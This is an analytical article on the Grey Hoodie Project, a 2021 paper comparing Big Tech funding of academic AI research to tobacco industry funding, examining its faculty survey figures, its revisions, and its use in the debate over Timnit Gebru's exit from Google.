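# How the Grey Hoodie Project was received during the debate over Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

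## The paper, its funding data and Gebru's exit

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies' funding of university researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) with the tobacco industry's funding of health research in the twentieth century. The Abdallas worked at the University of Toronto and Harvard Medical School. They posted a first version, the preprint, on 28 September 2020. A revised version, the conference paper, followed in May 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

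Timnit Gebru's exit from Google came between the paper's two versions. On 2 December 2020 Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. Google said that she had resigned. She and her managers had been fighting over a different paper, on the risks of language models. The Grey Hoodie preprint was nine weeks old by then, and people arguing over Gebru's exit soon brought it up because it seemed to bear on the same worry, that the companies that build AI also pay many of the people who study its harms. That worry combines two separate questions. Gebru's exit is evidence about whether a company controls the research of its own employees, while the Abdallas' survey is about universities, where the question is whether company grants shape what researchers do.

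### The tobacco comparison

The Abdallas argue that money from technology companies can skew academic work on AI even if nobody means it to. They say they cannot prove intent. Historians can learn the tobacco companies' motives from internal documents that lawsuits made public, but no lawsuit had done the same for the technology companies when the Abdallas wrote. Their proposed mechanism is that researchers need grants, so they drift towards questions that a funder will pay for. Researchers who have spent time around a company, as interns or fellows, may also adopt its idea of what an ethical problem is and how to solve it, usually with better engineering.

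The Abdallas define Big Tech as 14 companies. Ten are American (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Uber), and the others are Alibaba and Huawei from China, Samsung from South Korea and Element AI from Canada. They chose the list through discussions and a vote with people outside the project. They left out firms such as Oracle, Cisco, Adobe and Netflix, reasoning that a longer list could only strengthen their conclusions. That holds at least for the counts, since adding companies could not lower them.

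The title plays on Project Whitecoat, a covert programme that the cigarette maker Philip Morris planned with its lawyers in the late 1980s to fight restrictions on second-hand smoke. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* describes the recruiting method using the industry's own documents. Philip Morris wanted European scientists with no past links to tobacco. Coordinators or lawyers asked them whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco at first, then collected CVs and dropped the obvious anti-smokers. One consultant went on to research whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. The Abdallas replaced the scientist's white coat with the programmer's hoodie, and say the name refers to "the buying out of technical academics". That phrase is harsher than their thesis supports, because Whitecoat was a deliberate plot and they say they have no proof of one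 in technology.

From the tobacco literature they take four purposes that paying for university research can serve, and they look for a technology counterpart to each.

A company can fund research to look responsible. The tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists, mostly for work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. In a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported. The Abdallas compare the council to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to develop good practices. The human rights group Access Now later left the partnership, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

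Money can also buy influence over a university's events and decisions. Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a law conference at the University of Toronto because law students there had helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The Abdallas looked at who sponsors and organises events at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. Every workshop on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation, except a 2018 workshop on financial services, which featured four heads of AI from big banks. The comparison is uneven because the workshop count shows only that people with company ties were among the organisers, while Imperial Tobacco punished a faculty for its students' actions.

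The Grey Hoodie Project also discusses influence over what individual scientists study. The people who gave out the tobacco council's money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous. For the conference paper, the Abdallas added their most pointed technology example, Google's instruction to its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. But that instruction went to Google's employees. The Abdallas suggest that company grants to universities may pass through similar public relations checks, though their evidence shows only that this is possible.

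Finally, a company can look for academics who already tend to agree with it and promote their views. The tobacco industry did this with Whitecoat. The Abdallas' technology examples include former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who used a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

The Abdallas concede that the tobacco analogy is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done society more good than harm, and it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy. They kept it partly for effect. Early readers had told them peer review was enough protection, and they found readers engaged more critically once tobacco came up.

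"The Grey Hoodie Project" favors sequestration, which means ending or sharply limiting financial ties between an industry and those who study it, not just disclosing them. It would apply this to research on technology's effects on society, and is more accepting of company money for research on purely technical problems. In the meantime, it calls for every researcher to post full funding information online and every university to publish its position on direct funding from Big Tech.

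### The faculty survey

The paper's main numbers come from a survey of computer science faculty at four universities: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and Toronto. The Abdallas took the faculty list from each department's website and kept only research faculty on the tenure track, excluding emeritus professors, which left 267 people.

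The Grey Hoodie Project counted a person as working on AI if the department's page listed AI among that person's interests. To count as working on AI ethics, a person needed at least one paper on the ethics or societal impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. This standard was low enough to include a theorist with a single article on fairness. The survey left out philosophers and lawyers who wrote only about fairness, because they worked in other departments.

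For each person the Abdallas then tried to answer three questions from public web pages and CVs:

- Has this person ever won a grant or award from a Big Tech company?
- Did Big Tech pay for any part of this person's graduate or postdoctoral work?
- Has this person ever worked for Big Tech, including as an intern, consultant or visiting researcher?

The Grey Hoodie Project coded each answer as yes, no or unknown. It counted a yes on grants and awards as direct funding, and a yes to any of the three as a financial association. The second definition is broad enough to include Mohamed Abdalla himself, who disclosed a past internship at Google.

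The percentages in the paper cover only people whose public pages gave enough information to record their funding as a yes or a no. The table below gives the counts from Abdalla and Abdalla. The last column is a range calculated from those counts, counting every unknown as a no at the low end and as a yes at the high end.

| Faculty group | Tie to Big Tech | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known | Possible share of all |
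|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | Direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | Direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics paper | Direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All computer science | Financial association | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI | Financial association | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| AI ethics paper | Financial association | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

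The 58% figure for ethics faculty matters most to the argument. The four departments had 49 people with an ethics paper. From public pages, the Abdallas could determine whether 33 of them had received direct funding from Big Tech, and 19 had, which gives 58%. They could not tell for the other 16. If none of the 16 had ever taken a Big Tech grant, the true share would be 39% (19 of 49). If all of them had, it would be 71% (35 of 49). A majority is therefore quite possible, but the survey does not establish one, and some later writers quoted the 58% without saying that it covered only faculty whose funding status was known.

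The percentage based on the 33 may be too high for the full 49. One line about a Google award on a sparse web page was enough for a yes, but a no required a CV full enough to rule out an award, so professors with sparse pages were more likely to be left out of the percentage if they had no award. The problem is worse for financial association, where one yes out of three is enough. The Abdallas also treated published CVs as complete, which pushes the percentage down, because a professor who left a company award off a CV was counted as a no. The published counts are not enough to work out the net effect of these two errors.

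The Abdallas write that the percentages rise when they narrow the survey from all computer science faculty to those with an ethics paper, and the share with direct funding does rise from 52% to 58%. But the share among AI faculty in general is also 58% (48 of 83), so the survey provides no evidence that companies single out ethics work for grants. The Abdallas had included the AI group because they suspected that Big Tech's growing interest in AI, regardless of ethics, might be a confounder. The wider measure does show a difference, with 97% for the ethics group and 88% for the AI group, but the ethics group has only 33 people, so the gap amounts to about three of them.

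These data do not show how the money affects research. The published survey gives no amounts or dates, so it counts a small award early in a career the same as a grant that keeps a whole lab running. The Abdallas also did not compare the work of funded and unfunded researchers to see whether the funded ones are less critical of Big Tech. Studies of tobacco industry funding did make such comparisons, and the Abdallas cite their finding that symposiums with tobacco sponsors were more skewed and of poorer quality than others. Without a similar test for AI, the inference that funding ties influence research rests on the analogy with tobacco and on general research about conflicts of interest.

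The Abdallas sometimes exceed this limit. In the conference paper they write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", and conclude that the companies can influence what these people work on. The sentence does not mention the faculty whose funding is unknown, and it treats a grant received at any time in a career as a present need.

Google directly funded 44 faculty members across the four departments, more than any other funder, compared with 25 for Microsoft and 14 for Amazon. The tables contain a few small errors. In the breakdown of AI faculty's financial associations by university, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the rows for ethics faculty. As a result, the four university rows add up to 61 yes answers and 103 people, while the total line lists 75 and 135. The direct funding counts also include 135 AI faculty, so the mistake is probably limited to the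 two repeated rows and doesn't affect the 88% figure. The company totals for Microsoft and IBM are each off by one.

The Abdallas also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI and society published after 2015. Of the 17 articles they found, 10 had at least one author with a financial tie to Big Tech at some point.

All these figures date from 2020. The data on ethics papers stop in April of that year, and the list of companies reflects which ones mattered then. The four departments are also among the richest and best connected in the field, and the Abdallas warn that the pattern does not generalise to all academics.

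### Gebru's exit from Google

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was already well known for a study with Joy Buolamwini that found commercial face-analysis software nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field.

In the autumn of 2020, Gebru, the University of Washington linguist Emily M. Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can produce fluent text. Google had already built one of them, BERT, into its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised four risks from the draft: training the models uses a lot of energy and money, the training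 text is too large for anyone to check for abusive or biased language, the models draw research effort away from other approaches, and people can use their fluent output to deceive. The paper surveyed earlier studies and included no new experiments.

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. About a week before Thanksgiving, the Google executive Megan Kacholia gave Gebru until 27 November to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several team members. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the objections, which he could read to her but not send. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.

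On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. In the other, sent to an internal list for women in Google's AI lab, she accused the company of silencing marginalised voices and dismissed its diversity programmes as useless. Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed. She added that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

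Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full along with Gebru's message to the list. Dean wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her demands, and that the company accepted her decision. The two sides agree on most of the sequence. Gebru offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them and ended her employment at once. Two points in Vice's reporting favour Gebru's description: California law treats such a case as a firing, and Bengio had known of no resignation.

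Dean also defended the decision on the paper, writing that the authors had given Google a day's notice instead of the required two weeks and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. In a statement the next day, which O'Brien of the Associated Press quoted, he wrote that such gaps had made Google uncomfortable with having its affiliation on the paper. His case on timing looks weak. As Vice reported, Google had approved the paper internally on 8 October, a day after Gebru submitted it, and her supporters at the company published figures showing that 41% of such reviews happened after the deadline. The complaint about missing literature is hard to reconcile with a draft that had 128 references and, according to MIT Technology Review, mentioned several efforts of the kind Dean meant. In any case, missing citations are an ordinary reason to revise a paper, and the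 conference's reviewers later accepted this one.

Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper. Some people at Google blamed the commercial value of language models, and others blamed a turf war with teams closer to the company's products. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper".

Employees and outside supporters signed a petition within days. By 15 December it had more than 2,600 signatures from Google staff and 4,300 from people in universities, industry and civil society. The signatories called Gebru's treatment "unprecedented research censorship". In the passage Gizmodo quoted, they asked Google Research to strengthen its commitment to research integrity and to support work that honours the company's AI principles. This demand concerned research inside Google, not the grants the Abdallas had counted.

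## Press coverage and the paper's use in the argument over Gebru's exit

### Coverage before the exit

Journalists covered the Grey Hoodie preprint within a week of its release, two months before Gebru's exit. On 4 October 2020 Wired ran a story by Will Knight headlined "Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech". In the conference paper, Abdalla and Abdalla quote Google's position from that story, that its collaborations with universities are "not driven by policy influence in any way".

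William Fitzgerald, who used to work in Google's policy and public relations department, disputed this on Twitter. He said he had himself deliberately used a professor to influence policy. His account is the closest thing in the dispute to inside testimony about Google and universities, but it is one former employee's recollection of one professor. It also concerns using an academic's standing in a policy fight, so it doesn't settle how Google chooses which research to fund.

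Two days after the Wired story, Auslender (2020) wrote in *This research was sponsored by Amazon* that technology companies were now paying for research to sway public debate, as tobacco and oil companies had done before them. Her opening example was a new AI centre at Columbia University, to which Amazon had promised $5 million over five years. On 17 November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, released a podcast interview with Mohamed Abdalla. The interview lasted about 80 minutes and included a segment on whether he had received criticism for the paper.

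### December 2020

Gebru's exit two weeks later gave people a new reason to bring up the paper, though her supporters did not bring it up at first. Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee, wrote within days that the affair was starting a conversation about the dangers of corporate-funded research. In alphabetworkers' *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* (2020), he also complained that every demand in the petition for Gebru amounted to asking Google to do better. He wanted outsiders to apply pressure, for example through shareholder lawsuits. Hahne did not mention the Abdallas, but their paper listed things for universities and researchers to do, which the petition did not.

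On 7 December, VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some academics had already begun to act. Their refusal could put some pressure on Google, because conferences rely on volunteer reviewers and Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than anyone else in the world.

Wired's 10 December account of corporate power over AI cited a study of faculty funding without naming it. The next day VentureBeat named the Grey Hoodie paper and discussed it alongside Gebru's firing, giving the survey's figure of nearly 60% for faculty with known funding sources. Gebru had told the site earlier that week that industry heavily influences AI conferences and that researchers need better options than corporate and military money, and the reporter linked her remarks to the survey.

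The Resistance AI workshop at NeurIPS had accepted the paper, which prompted the story. The workshop was about how AI has moved power towards governments and corporations, and how to move it back. Its organisers said they had grown frustrated with "AI for good" projects, which they thought companies could use for ethics washing, or using ethics work to look responsible and put off regulation. Gebru took part in several NeurIPS workshops that week, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

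The organisers also admitted that many of them were "adjacent to big tech and academia". One, Raphael Lopes, was a research associate at Google Brain, the company's AI lab. The Abdallas' method would have counted this workshop as another ethics event with a Big Tech organiser, yet it had just accepted a paper comparing Big Tech to the tobacco industry. This is only one workshop, but it shows that an organiser's affiliation is a poor guide to what a workshop will allow.

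VentureBeat also reported on a panel that morning at which Rediet Abebe, who co-founded Black in AI with Gebru and was about to join the Berkeley faculty, said she would refuse money from Google and called on more senior academics to speak up. She accepted that a single person might keep their funding separate from their work, but argued that if many people take money from the same source, there will be "a communal shift towards work that is serving that funding institution".

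VentureBeat did not report her citing the Abdallas, but this is the most defensible form of their argument. It involves no accusation of bias against anyone in particular, and researchers could check its prediction that a whole field's topics will drift towards what the field's main funders want. The Abdallas' survey can't confirm that prediction because it recorded only who took money.

VentureBeat also asked Terah Lyons, director of the Partnership on AI, which the Abdallas had compared to the Council for Tobacco Research, about ethics washing. Lyons said it takes time to change how Big Tech companies behave.

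### The paper in the 2021 press

By February 2021 journalists were using the survey as background. Schwab (2021), in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, called technology companies' influence over AI ethics "near total". Her story for Fast Company first described their ability to hire the best people and give them data and computing power. It then turned to universities, citing "a 2020 study of four top universities" for the finding that most AI ethics researchers with known funding had taken money from a technology company. The survey is weak support for "near total" because it covered only four departments and the funding of a third of the relevant faculty was unknown.

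Schwab's other university example better illustrates how money might steer research. Amazon and the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of computer science, were jointly paying for a programme on fairness in AI. This gave Amazon a conflict of interest, because it was helping to fund research into a problem that its own products may have. Abebe told Schwab that Amazon "has a lot to lose" from some of the ideas coming out of AI ethics.

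The fullest account of the paper came in April, when The Register published *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School who had seen a draft, thought the tobacco comparison provocative but said it had some merit. He was struck by the use of doubt. Tobacco companies used to ask who could know whether smoking causes cancer, and he said many academics now talk the same way about the harms of YouTube and similar platforms, as a reason for more funding and study. He wanted researchers to have more support, so that they would not depend on the companies they investigate, and independent researchers to have access to the companies' data.

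Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft would not comment. A Google spokesperson said the company had provided more than 6,500 grants to academic and external researchers over 15 years, and that its programmes take open applications and "give unrestricted funding to faculty and graduate students".

This reply deals with only one possible abuse, since Google can't dictate what a recipient does with an unrestricted grant. The Abdallas are mostly concerned with what happens before and after a grant is awarded, which the reply doesn't address. Applicants may choose a proposal they expect the company to like, company staff choose which proposals to fund, and a researcher who wants a second grant has a reason not to annoy the people who gave the first. The size of the programme doesn't help Google's case either, because the Abdallas' complaint is that so many academics depend on this money.

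The Register also repeated a point from the conference paper that was awkward for Google. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group, accused Google of paying scholars to support its policy interests. Google discounted the criticism because the group took money from Oracle, a hostile competitor. The Abdallas took this as Google conceding that funding matters. The point is fair, though a rival paying for a campaign against a company has a much more obvious motive than a company running an open grants programme.

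Mohamed Abdalla told The Register that, apart from Max Tegmark of MIT and the brothers' own supervisors, no professor had written directly to support the paper's ideas, though some had agreed with it on social media. Tegmark co-founded the institute behind the November podcast. Abdalla believed that many researchers fundamentally disagreed with the paper and that others were wary of saying what they thought.

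In May Abdalla told Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, a New Statesman interview, that events since the preprint had turned it "from a theoretical paper into a practical, applied paper". Williams listed three of these events:

- In October 2020 a leaked document showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" to resist European Commission plans for more competition in digital advertising.
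- In December Gebru said that Google had fired her.
- Later that month leaked documents showed Google encouraging its researchers to "strike a positive tone".

Only the October leak is about academics outside the company, and it got far less attention than Gebru's exit. It also fits Fitzgerald's story of using a professor to influence policy. But a plan to call on friendly academics doesn't show that grants made them friendly, since they may have agreed with Google all along.

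Abdalla also told Williams that he expected little to change, because the first university or researcher to give up company money would lose out while everyone else kept theirs. He suggested a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, but expected senior computer scientists with close industry ties to resist it.

Writers continued to repeat the tobacco comparison. Balkan (2021) quoted the paper in a blog post arguing that "we are institutionally corrupt", joining the same two passages that VentureBeat had printed in December. In July, Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021) reported in *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* that Google had given tens of millions of pounds to academics working on issues close to its business. They credited the comparison to "a recent scientific paper". The Abdallas' paper was also about tech companies funding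 academics, a different subject from Gebru's exit.

### Refused grants and suspended sponsorships

In spring 2021 some academics began turning Google down, as the Abdallas might have hoped, but gave reasons that had little to do with the paper. By then Google had also fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents.

Luke Stark studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario. According to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN Business story, he applied for a Google Research Scholar award in late November 2020 because he thought Google was building a very strong ethical AI team. When Google offered him $60,000 the following March, he declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". He said he would be open to working with Google again if it addressed the harm it had done. Google said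 he was the first person to turn down one of its 6,500 grants.

Vijay Chidambaram, who works on storage systems at the University of Texas at Austin, had received $30,000 from Google in 2018 and said he could no longer accept its money because of how it treated its employees. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a roboticist at Cornell, skipped an invitation-only event for the same reason. CNN did not report any of the three arguing that company money distorts university research. Stark said he could refuse because his department had enough money and that many others could not, which fits Abdalla's point about who can afford to go first.

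In early March the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which had accepted Gebru's language model paper, suspended Google's sponsorship. The Abdallas had used FAccT as an example, noting that Google had sponsored it in each of its first three years. VentureBeat therefore mentioned their survey as background in *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, but the organisers did not. Michael Ekstrand, the sponsorship co-chair, said only that Google's sponsorship in 2021 would not serve the community's interests and would hinder the conference's strategic plan. FAccT's reviewers had given the Grey Hoodie paper the lowest possible scores.

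The suspension was also much narrower than the sequestration the Abdallas favour. It did not extend to DeepMind, another sponsor owned by Google's parent company. Ekstrand told Times Higher Education (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*) that Google would be "on equal footing with any other organisation" when FAccT reviewed its policy for the next year.

In May, three groups that support under-represented researchers ended their sponsorship relationship with Google over its treatment of Gebru, Mitchell and the recruiter April Christina Curley. The groups, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP (2021), wanted Google to allow research critical of its own products. Their letter doesn't mention the Abdallas or university grants.

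### Universities as an alternative to Google

Gebru herself cited the paper at the EmTech MIT conference in 2021. Brown reported in *Ex-Google researcher* that she proposed stronger whistleblower protection, anti-discrimination law and labour law for people working inside technology companies. She then explained why leaving for a university was not a simple way out. In her experience, academia had its own problems with gatekeeping and harassment, and it didn't reward long-term research. She used the Grey Hoodie paper to add that Big Tech was paying for university research too, which is the subject the paper was written to address.

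Gebru responded by launching an independent institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a year after her exit. It started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. DAIR doesn't depend on Big Tech for money, but it still needs funders. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, Gebru planned to go to other philanthropists if DAIR's research upset one of its funders. That is a reasonable safeguard as long as the foundations don't all dislike the same kinds of work.

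Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, made a similar case in her essay "The Steep Cost of Capture". She compared Big Tech's hold on academic AI to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. She puts more weight on the data and computing power that AI researchers need and a handful of companies control. If she is right, a ban on company grants would fix only part of the problem, since a professor without company funding might still depend on a company's computers.

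Others worried about losing internal critics. Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru, who will hold Big Tech accountable?* argued that companies generally dismiss outside researchers, so ethics teams with access to internal data and senior executives are important. But Gebru told the Washington Post that even while she worked at Google, she had found it easier to change the company's policy through outside pressure.

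### From Google's employees to university grants

The best evidence that Google controlled its own researchers came out three weeks after Gebru's exit. In Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin described a new "sensitive topics" review, in which Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking on subjects such as face analysis, sentiment analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. Reuters also listed bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry and systems that recommend content as sensitive topics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Three employees told Dave and Dastin that the policy had begun in June, months before Gebru submitted her paper.

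Abdalla and Abdalla write broadly that Google "tells its scientists" to strike a positive tone, but that famous phrase came from one senior manager reviewing one study of recommendation technology. The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite the requirement to consult policy and public relations staff, which supports their point better.

The Abdallas use the Reuters report to extend their argument from Google's staff to universities in two steps. They first argue that the company's public relations goals must at least affect academics who work directly with its researchers. This is plausible, because a paper with a Google author has to go through Google's review even if the other authors work at a university. But Gebru's case shows a limit to that control. A draft of the language model paper that VentureBeat obtained listed four Google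 researchers besides her. Google could remove its employees' names, but her co-author Emily Bender worked at a university, and the two of them published the paper at FAccT anyway.

The comparison with Gebru depends on the second step, to university grants that "may undergo similar public relations clearances", but the Abdallas give no example of this happening. A company also has different reasons to review its employees' papers and the university research it funds. An employee's paper carries the company's name, and the company may have to answer for it, while a professor's paper appears under the university's name.

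Stark's award is even slight evidence to the contrary. Google offered to fund a project on how companies are rolling out AI that detects emotions, a subject close to the face and sentiment analysis for which Google's own researchers had to consult the public relations team. The offer shows that a sensitive subject was not enough to rule a proposal out. But one offer can't show that Google doesn't screen grants, and Google made this one while it was under heavy criticism for its treatment of ethics researchers.

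Supporting the second step would require knowing who at a company reads grant applications and whether policy or public relations staff can block them. The rejected applications would be especially useful. If proposals critical of the company failed more often than equally good ones on neutral subjects, that would be evidence of a filter.

Even those records would not show a less visible effect that the Abdallas describe, in which researchers guess what a company wants and never write a critical proposal. Detecting it would require comparing what researchers worked on before and after they sought company money, and comparing them with similar researchers who never sought it.

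## Reviewers' objections and the changes to the text

Reviewers at two conferences, FAccT and AIES, disagreed sharply about the Grey Hoodie paper. Mohamed Abdalla described their scores to The Register in April 2021, and it added his account to the end of *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*. He said that every FAccT reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score, which he called rare because reviewers usually differ. At AIES, he said, two of the three reviewers gave it the highest possible score and the third scored it one step lower. Abdalla is the only source for these scores, and he didn't tell The Register what the FAccT reviewers had objected to.

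The FAccT and AIES reviewers probably read different texts. FAccT's submission deadline was 7 October 2020, according to ACM FAccT's *Important Dates*, so its reviewers must have had something close to the first preprint, posted nine days earlier. AIES took papers until 31 January 2021, according to AIES's *Important Dates*, and by then the Abdallas had revised the paper twice.

Gebru left Google between the two deadlines, which may have made the AIES reviewers more receptive to the paper. They had probably heard about her exit, and by January the Abdallas had added the Reuters report on Google's review of its own scientists. But there is no evidence that her exit caused the acceptance, and the revisions or a different set of reviewers could explain the better scores just as well.

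In the same year, FAccT accepted the language model paper that Google had tried to stop. This is hard to reconcile with the cynical view that its reviewers were protecting the conference, which the Abdallas had criticised for taking Google's money.

Williams reported in May that academics at "another conference" had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", but did not name the conference. FAccT is the obvious candidate, though this is only a guess, since the Abdallas may have tried a third conference. The timing fits FAccT, which was due to send out its decisions on 11 December. In the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), a podcast released on 17 November, Abdalla said he had met pushback on these ideas before, but none from academics on this paper apart from some criticism in Wired.

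### What the Abdallas rewrote

Whether it was fair to call the paper "conspiratorial" depends partly on the version. The Abdallas posted four versions, on 28 September and 12 October 2020 and on 4 January and 27 April 2021, the last of which is the conference paper. In the first, they wrote that Big Tech "is actively distorting" the academic landscape to suit its needs. That sounds like an accusation of deliberate interference, and a reviewer could fairly have called it conspiratorial. In the conference paper, they wrote that Big Tech "can actively distort" the landscape, a claim about what the money makes possible.

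The Abdallas also added a statement that they do not accuse Big Tech of trying to influence universities, because they cannot prove it. They believe instead that industry funding "warps academia regardless of intentionality". This answers the charge of conspiracy, but it makes the rest of the argument harder to prove, because evidence of a funder's intent would not be enough. The Abdallas would have to show that the research itself was warped, and their survey can't show that.

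In the early abstract, Abdalla and Abdalla also promised to demonstrate Big Tech's effect on universities "in a rigorous manner". The phrase was still in the abstract used to advertise a public talk on 9 October, but it is not in the conference paper. They were right to drop it, because so much of the survey depended on what professors chose to put on their web pages. They also added a passage on the limits of the tobacco analogy.

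Other changes strengthened the paper's claims. The Abdallas first wrote that their figures on professors and journal authors demonstrated a "perceived" conflict of interest. They kept that word in January, but by April they were calling the conflict "clear", "regardless of intentions". This is partly an improvement, because a conflict of interest can exist without anyone intending it. A professor who holds a Google grant while writing about how to regulate Google has one, however good the work is. But the figures count ties from any point in a career, and a professor who spent a summer at IBM twenty years ago doesn't have a clear conflict today.

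In January the Abdallas wrote that repeated exposure to a company's idea of ethics "may" lead people to adopt it. By April they had changed "may" to "is likely to", without citing new evidence in that passage. They also added to the preprint the sentence about 58% of AI ethics faculty looking to Big Tech for money. Overall, the Abdallas became more careful in describing the companies' motives but interpreted their own data less carefully.

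It isn't clear who prompted which change. In its conference version, "The Grey Hoodie Project" thanks the reviewers from AIES and the Resistance AI workshop, and people who offered constructive criticism on Twitter, but doesn't mention FAccT's reviewers.

### Is tobacco a fair comparison?

Critics can object that cigarettes, unlike search engines, kill their users. The Abdallas concede much of this and add that it is harder to say who caused the harm when a technology company only supplies a tool that somebody else uses, as it often does, for example by selling face recognition to the police. On the podcast, the host Lucas Perry argued that the tobacco industry could have become responsible only by dismantling itself, whereas technology will remain. Abdalla agreed with this distinction and said he assumed that Mark Zuckerberg had founded Facebook because he cared about connecting people.

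One of the Abdallas' two reasons for keeping the comparison is that the history of tobacco funding can "help us know what to look for". This seems reasonable even if the two industries aren't equally harmful. For example, someone who knows that tobacco lawyers vetted grant proposals has a good reason to ask who vets them at Google.

The comparison is weaker where the Abdallas treat a resemblance as a finding. In 1954 cigarette makers placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health first while privately accepting the research that linked smoking to cancer. The Abdallas call Zuckerberg's 2018 opening statement to Congress analogous. He apologised for not preventing abuse of Facebook, they write, but left out internal emails in which staff discussed companies breaking its rules on collecting data. Both statements omitted something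 damaging, but Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook had allowed harm, while the cigarette makers tried to make people doubt that smoking was harmful.

The Abdallas also use the tobacco analogy for its effect on readers, and they openly say they want "to leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. Admitting this is better than hiding it, but disgust at Philip Morris is not evidence about Google. The analogy, which the Abdallas themselves call "polarizing", can also backfire, because a reader who feels accused of taking tobacco money may stop listening.

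Frank Pasquale, the law professor who saw merit in the comparison, defended it on similar grounds. He told The Register that people need "concrete metaphors" for online harms because the effects of technology firms' irresponsible decisions are difficult to illustrate. His argument supports the analogy as a way of explaining those harms but doesn't strengthen the Abdallas' evidence.

Pasquale's point about doubt is more substantial. He thought this "merchants-of-doubt approach" had held off a lot of lawmaking. But the tobacco companies professed doubt about something they privately accepted. An academic who says the harms of YouTube are uncertain may be right, and finding out requires more research, which Pasquale also wants.

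### Peer review and proof of influence

Some early readers trusted peer review to protect research. The Abdallas answer that medicine and public health have peer review too, and that nobody in those fields saw it as a solution to tobacco money. This is their best reply, since a reviewer can catch a bad method in a submitted paper but can't see the papers that nobody wrote because no company would pay for them. A field could publish a hundred sound papers on making face recognition equally accurate for everyone and hardly any on whether the police should have it.

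The Abdallas have more trouble with the objection that funding doesn't prove influence. They respond partly by shifting the burden of proof. They write that studies in other fields have found that industry money biases research, yet many computer scientists dismiss the worry "without offering evidence to the contrary". On the podcast, Abdalla similarly said that anyone who thinks technology money is different should have to justify it. This is a good argument for caution, because if sponsors skewed results in medicine, universities shouldn't assume that computer science is immune. But it doesn't establish that industry funding "warps academia", which the Abdallas say they believe.

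The Abdallas' examples don't show that industry funding affects how institutions behave. One is the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry. The Abdallas say it has largely kept quiet about ethical issues involving its funders. They accept that the funding may not be the reason, but call it unreasonable to think that the risk of losing a third of its budget has no effect. That is plausible, but many research institutes avoid public controversy, so the Abdallas would need to compare Vector with a similar institute that takes no company money.

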